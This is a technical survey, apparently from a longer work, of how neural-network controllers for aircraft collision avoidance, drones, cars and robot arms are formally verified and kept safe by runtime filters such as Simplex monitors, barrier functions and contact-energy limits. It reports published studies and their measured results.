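Requirements such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is directly ahead" cover only a few kinds of encounter. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a way to generate more requirements. The researchers started with about 2.7 million inputs whose correct advisory was known and grouped neighbouring inputs with the same advisory. For each group, they used Reluplex to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout the surrounding region, including at untested points.

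The proofs cover 177 input regions. In 125 of these, the network always gives the expected advisory, and in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories. For some inputs, a network advises a strong right turn when it should report "clear of conflict", and the developers confirmed such errors.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use such regions as contracts in a larger proof. In their example, a car must stop for a red light. One proof shows that the car stops within three seconds if its network outputs "red", and another shows that the network outputs "red" for every image in certain regions. Together they show that the car stops for those images. The proof does not cover images outside the regions, so the car needs a monitor that detects them and triggers a safe response.

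### Correct advice is not yet separation

Suppose an intruder is directly ahead, and the network advises "strong left" one second and "strong right" the next. Each answer meets the requirement to turn, but after two seconds the drone is back on its original heading and, at 200 feet per second, has moved only about 10 feet sideways. If the network keeps alternating, the aircraft may still collide even though every answer is correct.

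The requirements so far concern one run of the network, and checking them is called open-loop verification. To show that aircraft stay apart, engineers need closed-loop verification, which follows the cycle of advice, movement and new advice. The proof then depends on how quickly the drone turns and what the intruder does.

### Following every encounter forwards

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analysed the safety of two notional systems that they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Both use networks with 125 ReLUs. They assumed that the drone receives new advice once per second.

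The method computes a reachable set in four steps:

1. Divide the input range into small cells. VerticalCAS needed 653,600.
2. Use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
3. Assume that the network could give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell, and calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Repeat this until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

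If the set stops changing without containing a collision, the system is safe for all time. Steps 2 and 3 both over-approximate, so a collision in the set may be a false alarm.

A near mid-air collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. For VerticalCAS and an intruder in level flight, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they first come within 500 feet horizontally. When they let the drone's acceleration differ from the advised value by up to 5 ft/s², the proven vertical separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than required. With a deviation of up to 6 ft/s², it fell to 12 feet, so the proof failed.

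The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. If an intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an older instruction to climb may end up above the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. The analysis took 227 hours of processor time for 74 million cells, even though it fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. It proved a separation of 1,046 feet if both aircraft keep exactly to the assumed turn rates, but the proof failed with even slight deviations. A retrained version tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but gave more alerts.

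The proof also failed under two other changes. If both aircraft had the same speed, the intruder could chase the drone in the over-approximated model. If the measured position could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, the network could give both "strong left" and "strong right" in many cells, which made endless reversals possible, as in the example of the alternating turns.

### Searching backwards from a collision

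The notional systems have smaller networks than the ACAS Xu prototype, and HorizontalCAS also has fixed speeds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds. To make the task as easy as possible for the drone, they assumed that its sensors are perfect, that it follows advice immediately and exactly, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

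One approach rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each of them. The size of the network hardly matters, and no verifier has to analyze its ReLUs.

Bak and Tran's search works backward from collisions. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are already at the same height. For each set, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It then repeats this step, one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, that collision cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet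 active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks. They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow drone begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but this is too late. In a more worrying case, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

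A third collision occurs after 159 seconds. Shortly before it, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the measured direction of the intruder jumps from $-180$ to $+180$ degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random simulation finds some of these failures, but not the most unusual ones. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different heights, most batches of 1.5 million encounters contained no collisions.

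Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded system. With intruders at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second but failed at 950 to 1,000. The proven range is roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, close to the speed of sound and far faster than most drones fly. The proof could also miss collisions because it checks for them only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks, since crossing it takes them less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

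These results are consistent with the earlier proofs. The backward search also found the rounded prototype safe at the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, where the drone is slightly faster than the intruder. The search took about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The collisions appear at combinations of speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer left out, often with a slow drone and a fast intruder.

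An engineer could also build the rounding into the real system. The proof would then apply to the program that runs on the drone, but the program's advice would be slightly less precise.

### Checking a network against a proven envelope

Both closed-loop methods have to follow the aircraft's motion and the network's decisions together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) handles them separately. It first proves in differential dynamic logic that a set of permitted actions is safe for unlimited time, then checks whether the network ever chooses an action outside that set.

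In the cruise-control proof of Loos and colleagues, for example, the follower must brake at 6 m/s² or harder when both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the gap is between 13.0 and 47.7 metres. If a neural network controls the follower, a verifier only has to search that range, at these speeds, for a gap at which the network commands weaker braking. If the same search finds no such gap at any speeds, the network never breaks the rule, and the existing proof shows that the cars never collide.

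In general, for a state $s$ and a network $N$, the verifier searches for a solution to

$$\text{invariant}(s) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{permitted}\big(s, N(s)\big).$$

This is an open-loop query, but its answer settles a closed-loop question, because the invariant already accounts for all future motion.

A counterexample shows that the network breaks the envelope's rule, but breaking the rule does not always lead to a collision. At a gap of 40 metres, the follower could hold its speed for another second and still stop with about 2 metres to spare. The rule forbids this because the follower might accelerate. A cautious envelope therefore rejects some networks that are safe.

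The queries contain squared speeds, which most network verifiers cannot process. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curves between straight lines and pass the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a counterexample, they find the region around it where no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The network is linear in that region, so an exact solver can check whether the violation is real. This avoids false alarms caused by the straight lines, and the method can list every region that contains a violation.

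The method took 47 to 300 seconds to prove an adaptive cruise control network safe or list all its counterexamples. Vertical collision avoidance took much longer. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", against an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
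|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

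In one counterexample, the network advises a descent after the drone has been told to climb, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The system switches networks whenever its advice changes, so the safety of the first two networks does not make the whole system safe. The finding that these two are safe also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories, and both have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

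The complete list of regions shows engineers where to retrain a network or use a fallback. A single counterexample gives much less guidance, since fixing the network there may leave thousands of other regions unchanged.

### Larger networks and other inputs

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified has 270 ReLUs. They found no comparable method for proving safety over unlimited time that had gone beyond 30 nodes. Some image classifiers in the 2026 competition are far larger, with millions of parameters, but the queries about them usually concern whether small changes to one picture can alter its classification. These queries cover a minute part of the input range, while a collision-avoidance proof has to cover every encounter. Even so, the best tool solved only 160 of 200 queries about two image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

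The difficulty of verification depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of ReLUs. ACAS Xu networks receive only five numbers, so dividing their ranges into cells is feasible. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Cell-based methods are infeasible at that size, and nobody has a formula that describes every image of an approaching aircraft. The closed-loop studies avoid this problem by assuming that other software has already measured distance, direction and speed. They also consider only one intruder at a time.

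### Research networks and systems in aircraft

These studies verified networks that are early prototypes or simplified imitations, not finished products. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published standards for ACAS Xu and for ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, cover up to 10,000 times as many states as the tables behind the imitations. Methods that check the input range cell by cell would need correspondingly more work.

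The memory problem that motivated the networks still exists. Christensen and colleagues report that the reduced ACAS Xu table needs at least 4 GB of memory, whereas the latest versions of one common flight computer have 512 MB. They combine a network with a small table. They run the network on every entry of the original table and store the correct advice for each entry that it gets wrong. The combined system then matches the original table at every entry, however badly the network was trained, although a worse network requires a larger extra table.

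The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes, and the networks alone reproduced at least 97% of the original table's entries. The combination was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for the notional horizontal system and more than 10 times smaller for the vertical system.

Checking the network against each entry in the table avoids the difficult verification of ReLUs, but it does not cover the points between entries, where real encounters usually lie. It also takes the table as the definition of correct behaviour, although the table may accept a small risk of collision in some encounters to avoid unnecessary alerts. Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin and colleagues found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe, so a network could reproduce its table perfectly and still fail to keep aircraft apart.

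## Correcting unsafe commands during operation

Engineers can use a safety filter to check each command just before the machine carries it out, instead of retraining a collision-avoidance network until no dangerous advice remains. The filter can check a person's commands as well as an agent's.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that saved a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

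### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS follows the Simplex design, in which a monitor switches control between an unverified agent or pilot and a verified backup controller. In each control cycle:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts, from a model of the machine, the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the backup could keep the machine within its limits from that state, the command goes through.
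4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

A state is recoverable if the backup can still succeed from it. A car that has not yet reached a red light but can no longer stop for it is in an unrecoverable state.

A machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states whatever the agent proposes, as with the stored fallback manoeuvres of automated cars. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the monitor and the backup must both run correctly in every control cycle for this guarantee to hold, so an operating system crash can remove the protection.

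Engineers can compute the recoverable states in advance, which makes the check very fast. But for complicated machines they usually find only some of these states, so the backup intervenes earlier than necessary. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check where it ends. This works for more complicated machines, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

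In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that with such checks during operation, the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. If the backup fails to produce a safe plan, the machine follows its stored plan, as automated cars do. In one of their case studies, neural networks fly groups of F-16s without collisions even though they sometimes issue unsafe commands.

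### Switching too late

The prediction in step 2 covers only a short time, and the machine may respond more slowly than the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path.

They first computed the states from which a simple path-following controller recovers. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller. They then reversed the agent's steering commands for a while, so the robot drove off its path until the monitor switched to the backup. The table shows the largest deviation from the path, in metres. The simulator and robot figures come from circular paths.

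| Look-ahead | Same model as the proof | Simulator with wheel slip | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A look-ahead of one control cycle, 0.05 seconds, was enough in 4,000 runs of the ideal model but did not work on the real robot. Because of wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, which the model leaves out, the robot could no longer recover by the time the monitor reacted. Only the look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within its limit in every setting.

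Jäger and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate a human operator and let it drive the robot. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs. The results are encouraging, but the look-ahead was chosen by trial and error, so the robot's safety no longer follows from the original proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding the missing physics to the model instead.

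If a person has to respond, the monitor must act even earlier. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulated a monitor that warns test pilots 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration, which leaves them hardly any time to react. They calibrated it on 50 simulated failures so that the share of missed warnings stays below a chosen rate. This guarantee holds only if the real aircraft comes from the same range of possible aircraft as the simulated ones.

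### Adjusting the command with a barrier function

Switching to full braking is a crude correction if driving slightly slower would be enough. A barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula $h$ for the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter requires each step to satisfy

$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}),$$

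where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For $\gamma = 0.2$, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, for example from 100 to 80 and then to 64. A margin that is positive now therefore cannot become negative.

The filter passes the agent's command $u_{\text{agent}}$ through unchanged if it meets this condition. Otherwise, the filter usually calculates the closest command that does, by minimising $\|u - u_{\text{agent}}\|^2$ over all commands $u$ that meet the condition and that the motors and brakes can carry out. The correction starts small and grows as the machine approaches the boundary.

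Hobbs and colleagues expect barrier filters to avoid a Simplex switch's abrupt back-and-forth, which can wear out motors and brakes. Jäger and colleagues warn that barrier filters can also chatter, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the correction on and off. Both may be right, since the correction is smooth in the mathematical model but real measurements are noisy.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use the following barrier function for two drones that should stay at least 100 metres apart:

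$$h = r^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}).$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of one drone relative to the other, $r$ is the distance between them, and $\mathbf{v}$ is their relative velocity. The product $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is negative when the drones approach each other, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Suppose two drones fly head-on at 20 m/s each, so that they close at 40 m/s, and $\alpha$ is 5 seconds. Then $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} = -40r$, and

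$$h = r^2 - 200r - 10{,}000.$$

This is zero at $r = 100 + \sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 241$ metres. If the drones closed at only 10 m/s, the boundary would be at 128 metres.

The filter has to intervene well before the boundary. With one decision per second and $\gamma = 0.2$, a drone may hold its speed only if the other drone is at least 528 metres away. At 400 metres, $h$ is 70,000. If the drone held its speed, one second later the distance would be 360 metres and $h$ would be 47,600, which is less than the required 56,000.

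The drones in this study can change speed by about 2.6 m/s per second but cannot leave their routes. Slowing down satisfies the condition at distances down to about 437 metres. Below that, no available command satisfies it, even though $h$ is still positive. No change of speed can resolve a head-on encounter on the same line, because these drones cannot fly slower than 7.5 m/s. A barrier function gives a guarantee only if every state with positive $h$ has an available command that satisfies the condition.

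### Flight tests on an F-16

Building the margin from a backup manoeuvre solves this problem, because the backup is then always an available command. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe flight tests of such a filter in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. They believe this was the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

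The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The filter simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and takes $h$ to be the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

Far from the limits, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the boundary $\lambda$ is 1, so only the backup's command is applied. The constant $\beta$ sets how suddenly control passes from one to the other.

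The team completed 14 test scenarios in five flights, and in many of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

- **Load:** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more. The measured load went over the limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft's response is more complicated than the model's. For this limit, the filter simply capped the command.
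- **Altitude:** The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It bobbed up and down mildly when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, and the filter began to act rather far above the floor.
- **Area:** The pilot flew straight at the edge of the permitted airspace. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the edge, then counteracted about 25 seconds of attempts to roll towards it.

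The filter also held the area and altitude limits when the pilot approached both at once, including in a ten-minute test with repeated attempts.

### From a human pilot to an AI pilot

A human flew all these tests, but VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot, and Singletary and colleagues name this as a use for the filter. The theorem covers any pilot, human or AI, whose commands do not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A network that selects from a few fixed advisories, as in ACAS Xu, does not strictly meet this condition.

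A person trying to break the limits tests the filter hard, perhaps harder than an AI pilot trying to complete a mission would. But an AI pilot could alternate between extreme commands many times per second, faster than a human can move the stick, which might bring out parts of the aircraft's response that the model omits. The load overshoots show that these parts matter. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits because the pilot and the backup worked against each other, and another pilot might cause a stronger oscillation.

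The human pilot was also a safeguard, and ended one test by taking over from the filter. An aircraft without a person on board needs some other protection if the filter fails. Fourteen successes are weak evidence of how often the filter would fail. Even if they had been independent random trials, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

The flights are good evidence that the filter works on a real aircraft against deliberate misuse. They don't show whether an AI pilot would fly well with its commands partly overridden, and a study of learned drone agents suggests that it might not.

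### Drones with degraded satellite navigation

Zongo and Wei tested whether a filter should change an agent's commands or the observations on which the agent bases them. They simulated package-delivery drones on crossing and merging routes, with about 65 aircraft per episode and 100 episodes per setting. Every second, each drone slows down, holds speed or speeds up according to a trained policy. The policy learned with accurate navigation and, under that condition, rarely lets two drones come within 100 metres of each other, the study's definition of a near mid-air collision.

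The researchers then degraded the satellite navigation. At the highest level, $R = 1$, a position could be wrong by up to 60 metres in each direction and a speed by up to 2 m/s. An imagined adversary chose the errors to make the other drones look further away and less threatening.

Both filters first calculate the most dangerous situation consistent with the observations, using an assumed upper bound on the degradation. With a bound of 0.7, for example, the calculation moves each of two drones up to 42 metres towards the other in each direction. The action filter then applies the barrier condition to this situation and replaces the policy's command if necessary. The observation filter instead gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds and carries out whatever it commands.

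Filtering the actions gave no measurable improvement. Filtering the observations, with a bound of 0.7, had a large effect:

| Degradation $R$ | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

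The average minimum distance between drones rose from 250 to 375 metres. With perfect navigation, however, the filter raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. That is about two versus eight in 100 episodes, so the rise could be chance. But Zongo and Wei plausibly attribute it to the policy reacting to dangers that do not exist. The effect was stronger with a bound of 1. A bound of 0.1 was too optimistic and gave little protection once $R$ reached 0.25.

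Zongo and Wei argue that the action filter failed because it looks one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. Overriding one command can spoil the whole sequence. With a bound of 1 and mild degradation, the filter overrode almost every command but prevented no more near collisions. Raising $\alpha$ to 20 seconds made the drones less safe than with no filter.

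They do not conclude that action filters are useless in general. Their barrier function was written by hand, the policy had never trained with it, and only coarse corrections were possible with three speed changes to choose from. Other researchers have had better results by training the policy and the barrier function together.

The action filter comes with a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy, which a regulator may require. With the observation filter, safety still depends on what the policy has learned, and there is no separate proof. Zongo and Wei present this as a trade-off between a guarantee and better measured results.

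But the guarantee holds only under its assumptions, and these apparently failed in the simulation. A command that met the barrier condition almost always existed, so in theory the filter should have prevented nearly all near collisions between drones that started at a safe distance. One likely reason it did not is that its prediction includes only the drone's own change of speed, while the other drone may be changing speed too. The guarantee also requires the navigation error to stay within the assumed bound. Both filters assume that the measured headings are correct, and an adversary who could falsify them might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

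Since the observation filter has no such guarantee to lose and performed far better, it seems the better choice for this policy when navigation is poor. Relaxing the filter would be better when navigation is good, but this requires a reliable measurement of navigation quality.

### Filters that conflict

A machine usually has several limits, and a correction for one may break another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. If separate filters handle these dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying out of the airspace. A single filter for both limits can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. VISTA uses a single filter, since one backup turn has to satisfy both the altitude and area limits.

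For barrier functions, a conflict means that no command satisfies all the conditions. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that with several requirements and limited actuators, a safe command may be available to the filter in only part of the state space.

Finding a safe command is harder for groups of robots, because each robot's safe command depends on what the others do. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, found that no command satisfied all the conditions in roughly half of the control steps in their simulations. They then gave more of the work of avoiding each collision to robots with more room to manoeuvre. This reduced the share of such steps to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out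 of 160, so 15% of the runs were still unsafe.

Robots can also get stuck if each keeps giving way to the other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) gives conditions that rule this out. Its filter may relax a barrier condition that cannot be met, and a larger safety margin compensates for this. Tuning the filter cannot remove the relaxation entirely, because there is a limit to how hard robots can brake.

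### Lost performance

Operators may switch off a filter that intervenes too often. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

To find out when an intervention counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would be too late. Intervening earlier would allow for larger errors in the model, but it would also interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

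A better backup can reduce this conflict. Jäger and colleagues combined two backup controllers, one that recovers from more situations and one that recovers faster. In the ideal model, the combination let the agent drift 0.44 metres from the path on average before the switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two controllers alone. The gain was small, and on the physical robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the combination was the only version that exceeded the 1-metre limit.

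Corrections can also improve one aspect of performance while worsening another. Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, simulated a fixed-wing drone whose learned supervisor adjusts the speed, altitude and heading commands sent to an ordinary autopilot. A filter limits these adjustments; it is inspired by barrier functions but lacks their guarantee. The average path error fell from 339 to 45 metres, but the airspeed error rose, which a test that measured only the path would have missed.

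### Protecting the car but not its mission

A command can be wrong even if it is safe for the vehicle. For example, a filter that checks distances and braking may not intervene when a delivery car skips a stop or takes a route for which it lacks the fuel, because neither error necessarily brings the car close to a collision.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach a goal within a fuel budget. They inserted faults into the high-level commands and compared several monitors in 108 runs each.

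| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Predicted vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor worked as designed, but its specification did not cover the mission. The third monitor checked the mission but usually detected problems too late to fix them. The fourth predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would leave the car unable to complete the mission safely. This fourth monitor also helped when a learned driving policy gave the commands. In 36 runs per method, the policy completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a vehicle-safety filter and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

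When the monitor looked only one step ahead, the success rate fell from 73% to 52% and the number of fallback actions about tripled. Looking further ahead also had a drawback, because in runs without faults the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far it looked.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the mission-level monitor. The fallback had activated in all of them, and in 24 the car also broke a vehicle-safety limit. The fallback only follows the lane and slows down, with no proof that this is enough in dense traffic. A better monitor would not have helped in most of these runs, because the car had no adequate manoeuvre to switch to.

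## Limiting robots that work beside people

Unlike a car in dense traffic, a robot arm can usually stop safely within a fraction of a second. But if it stops whenever somebody comes near, it gets little done at a shared workbench. Industry handles this in two ways. In speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can touch it. In power-and-force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only with a force or energy too low to cause harm.

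### Stopping before contact

Factories usually put a light curtain around the robot, which stops it when somebody crosses the beam. The curtain's distance depends on how far a person can move before the robot has stopped. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.72 metres in 0.45 seconds. If the robot needs that long to detect the hand and brake, it must react while the hand is still more than 0.72 metres away. ISO/TS 15066 also accounts for the robot's own movement and requires a distance of at least

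$$d_{\min} = k_H(t_1 + t_2) + k_R t_1 + B + \delta.$$

$k_H$ and $k_R$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_1$ is the time needed to detect the person and signal a stop, and $t_2$ is the time the robot needs to stop. $B$ is the robot's braking distance, and $\delta$ is an extra margin.

In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues turned this formula into a runtime monitor, a program that checks a specification while the machine operates. ARIAC is a factory automation contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Entrants program a simulated robot to collect parts from shelves, bins and a conveyor belt. In 2020, the score depended on factors such as choosing the right parts, placing them accurately and finishing quickly. A program could drive the robot into a simulated person and still get the highest score.

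The monitor receives both speeds and the distance 100 times per second. It needs no access to the control program, so it would work equally well with a learned one. Ferrando and colleagues set $t_1$ to 1 second, $t_2$ to 1.5 seconds, $B$ to zero and $\delta$ to 2.6 metres. With these values, a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s must stay at least 7.6 metres apart. In a trial with a sample program, the monitor logged an error when the robot was about to hit a person but did not stop the robot.

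The formula includes the person's speed but not the direction of movement. If somebody walks past a stationary robot at 1.6 m/s, the required distance is still 6.6 metres, so people can cause violations that no control program could prevent. Judges who deduct points for violations would have to exclude these cases.

### Touching without harm

Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which robots that stopped only after touching somebody reacted too late to reduce the first force peak much. A robot must therefore already be moving slowly enough when it makes contact.

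It is hard to prove anything about the contact itself. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. Pushing towards a position inside a stiff surface also produces large forces. Limiting the robot's energy before contact avoids much of this difficulty.

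The energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is the reflected mass, the robot's effective mass at the point and in the direction of impact. In one test by Thumm and colleagues, the arm's reflected mass was 4.26 kg. With this mass, the arm carries 0.13 joules at 0.25 m/s and reaches 0.7 joules at about 0.57 m/s. The table shows some of their energy limits and the speeds at which this arm would reach them.

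| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.26 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt part, hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt part, face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge, hand free to move | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Edge, clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

A fixed limit of 0.25 m/s would be unnecessarily slow for blunt contact with the hand, but too fast for contact with the face or for an edge that clamps a hand. The limits for blunt contact come from the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2, and those for edges come from experiments that used animal dew claws as a substitute for human skin.

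### How SARA shield checks a movement

A robot that knows where the person is can adjust its speed to the contact that could actually happen. Thumm and colleagues developed SARA shield, a safety filter that does this for any agent, including a learned one. In each control cycle, which takes 6 milliseconds on their robot, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the next short piece of the agent's planned motion and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
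2. It computes every place that each part of the robot and each part of the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped. Each body part may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s.
3. If a part of the robot and a body part could meet, it determines whether the contact could clamp the person or would leave the body part free to move away.
4. It compares the robot's energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
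5. If every possible contact is below its limit, the robot carries out the planned piece. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The robot starts at a standstill, so the induction argument for the stored fallback manoeuvres of automated cars applies here too.

The third step determines how fast the robot can move with a sharp tool. Clamping can happen between the robot and a fixed object such as a table, or between two parts of the robot. At first, the filter suspects clamping whenever the person's predicted region touches both surfaces. This would be true almost all the time at a workbench, so the filter rules out cases in which clamping is impossible:

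- The gap always stays wider than the body part. The filter uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, and somebody has to inform it if a particularly large person works beside the robot.
- Every point on the relevant part of the robot is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because another point on a rotating arm may be moving closer.
- The shape of the robot prevents these two parts from trapping anything.

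Two hands on top of each other need a wider gap than one hand. The filter therefore treats body parts that could touch as a single larger part. It adds their diameters and applies the limit of the most sensitive part among them.

SARA shield calculates the energy from the speeds of all joints up to the part that might hit the person. This calculation does not require the direction of impact, which the reflected mass depends on.

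### How much work the robot still gets done

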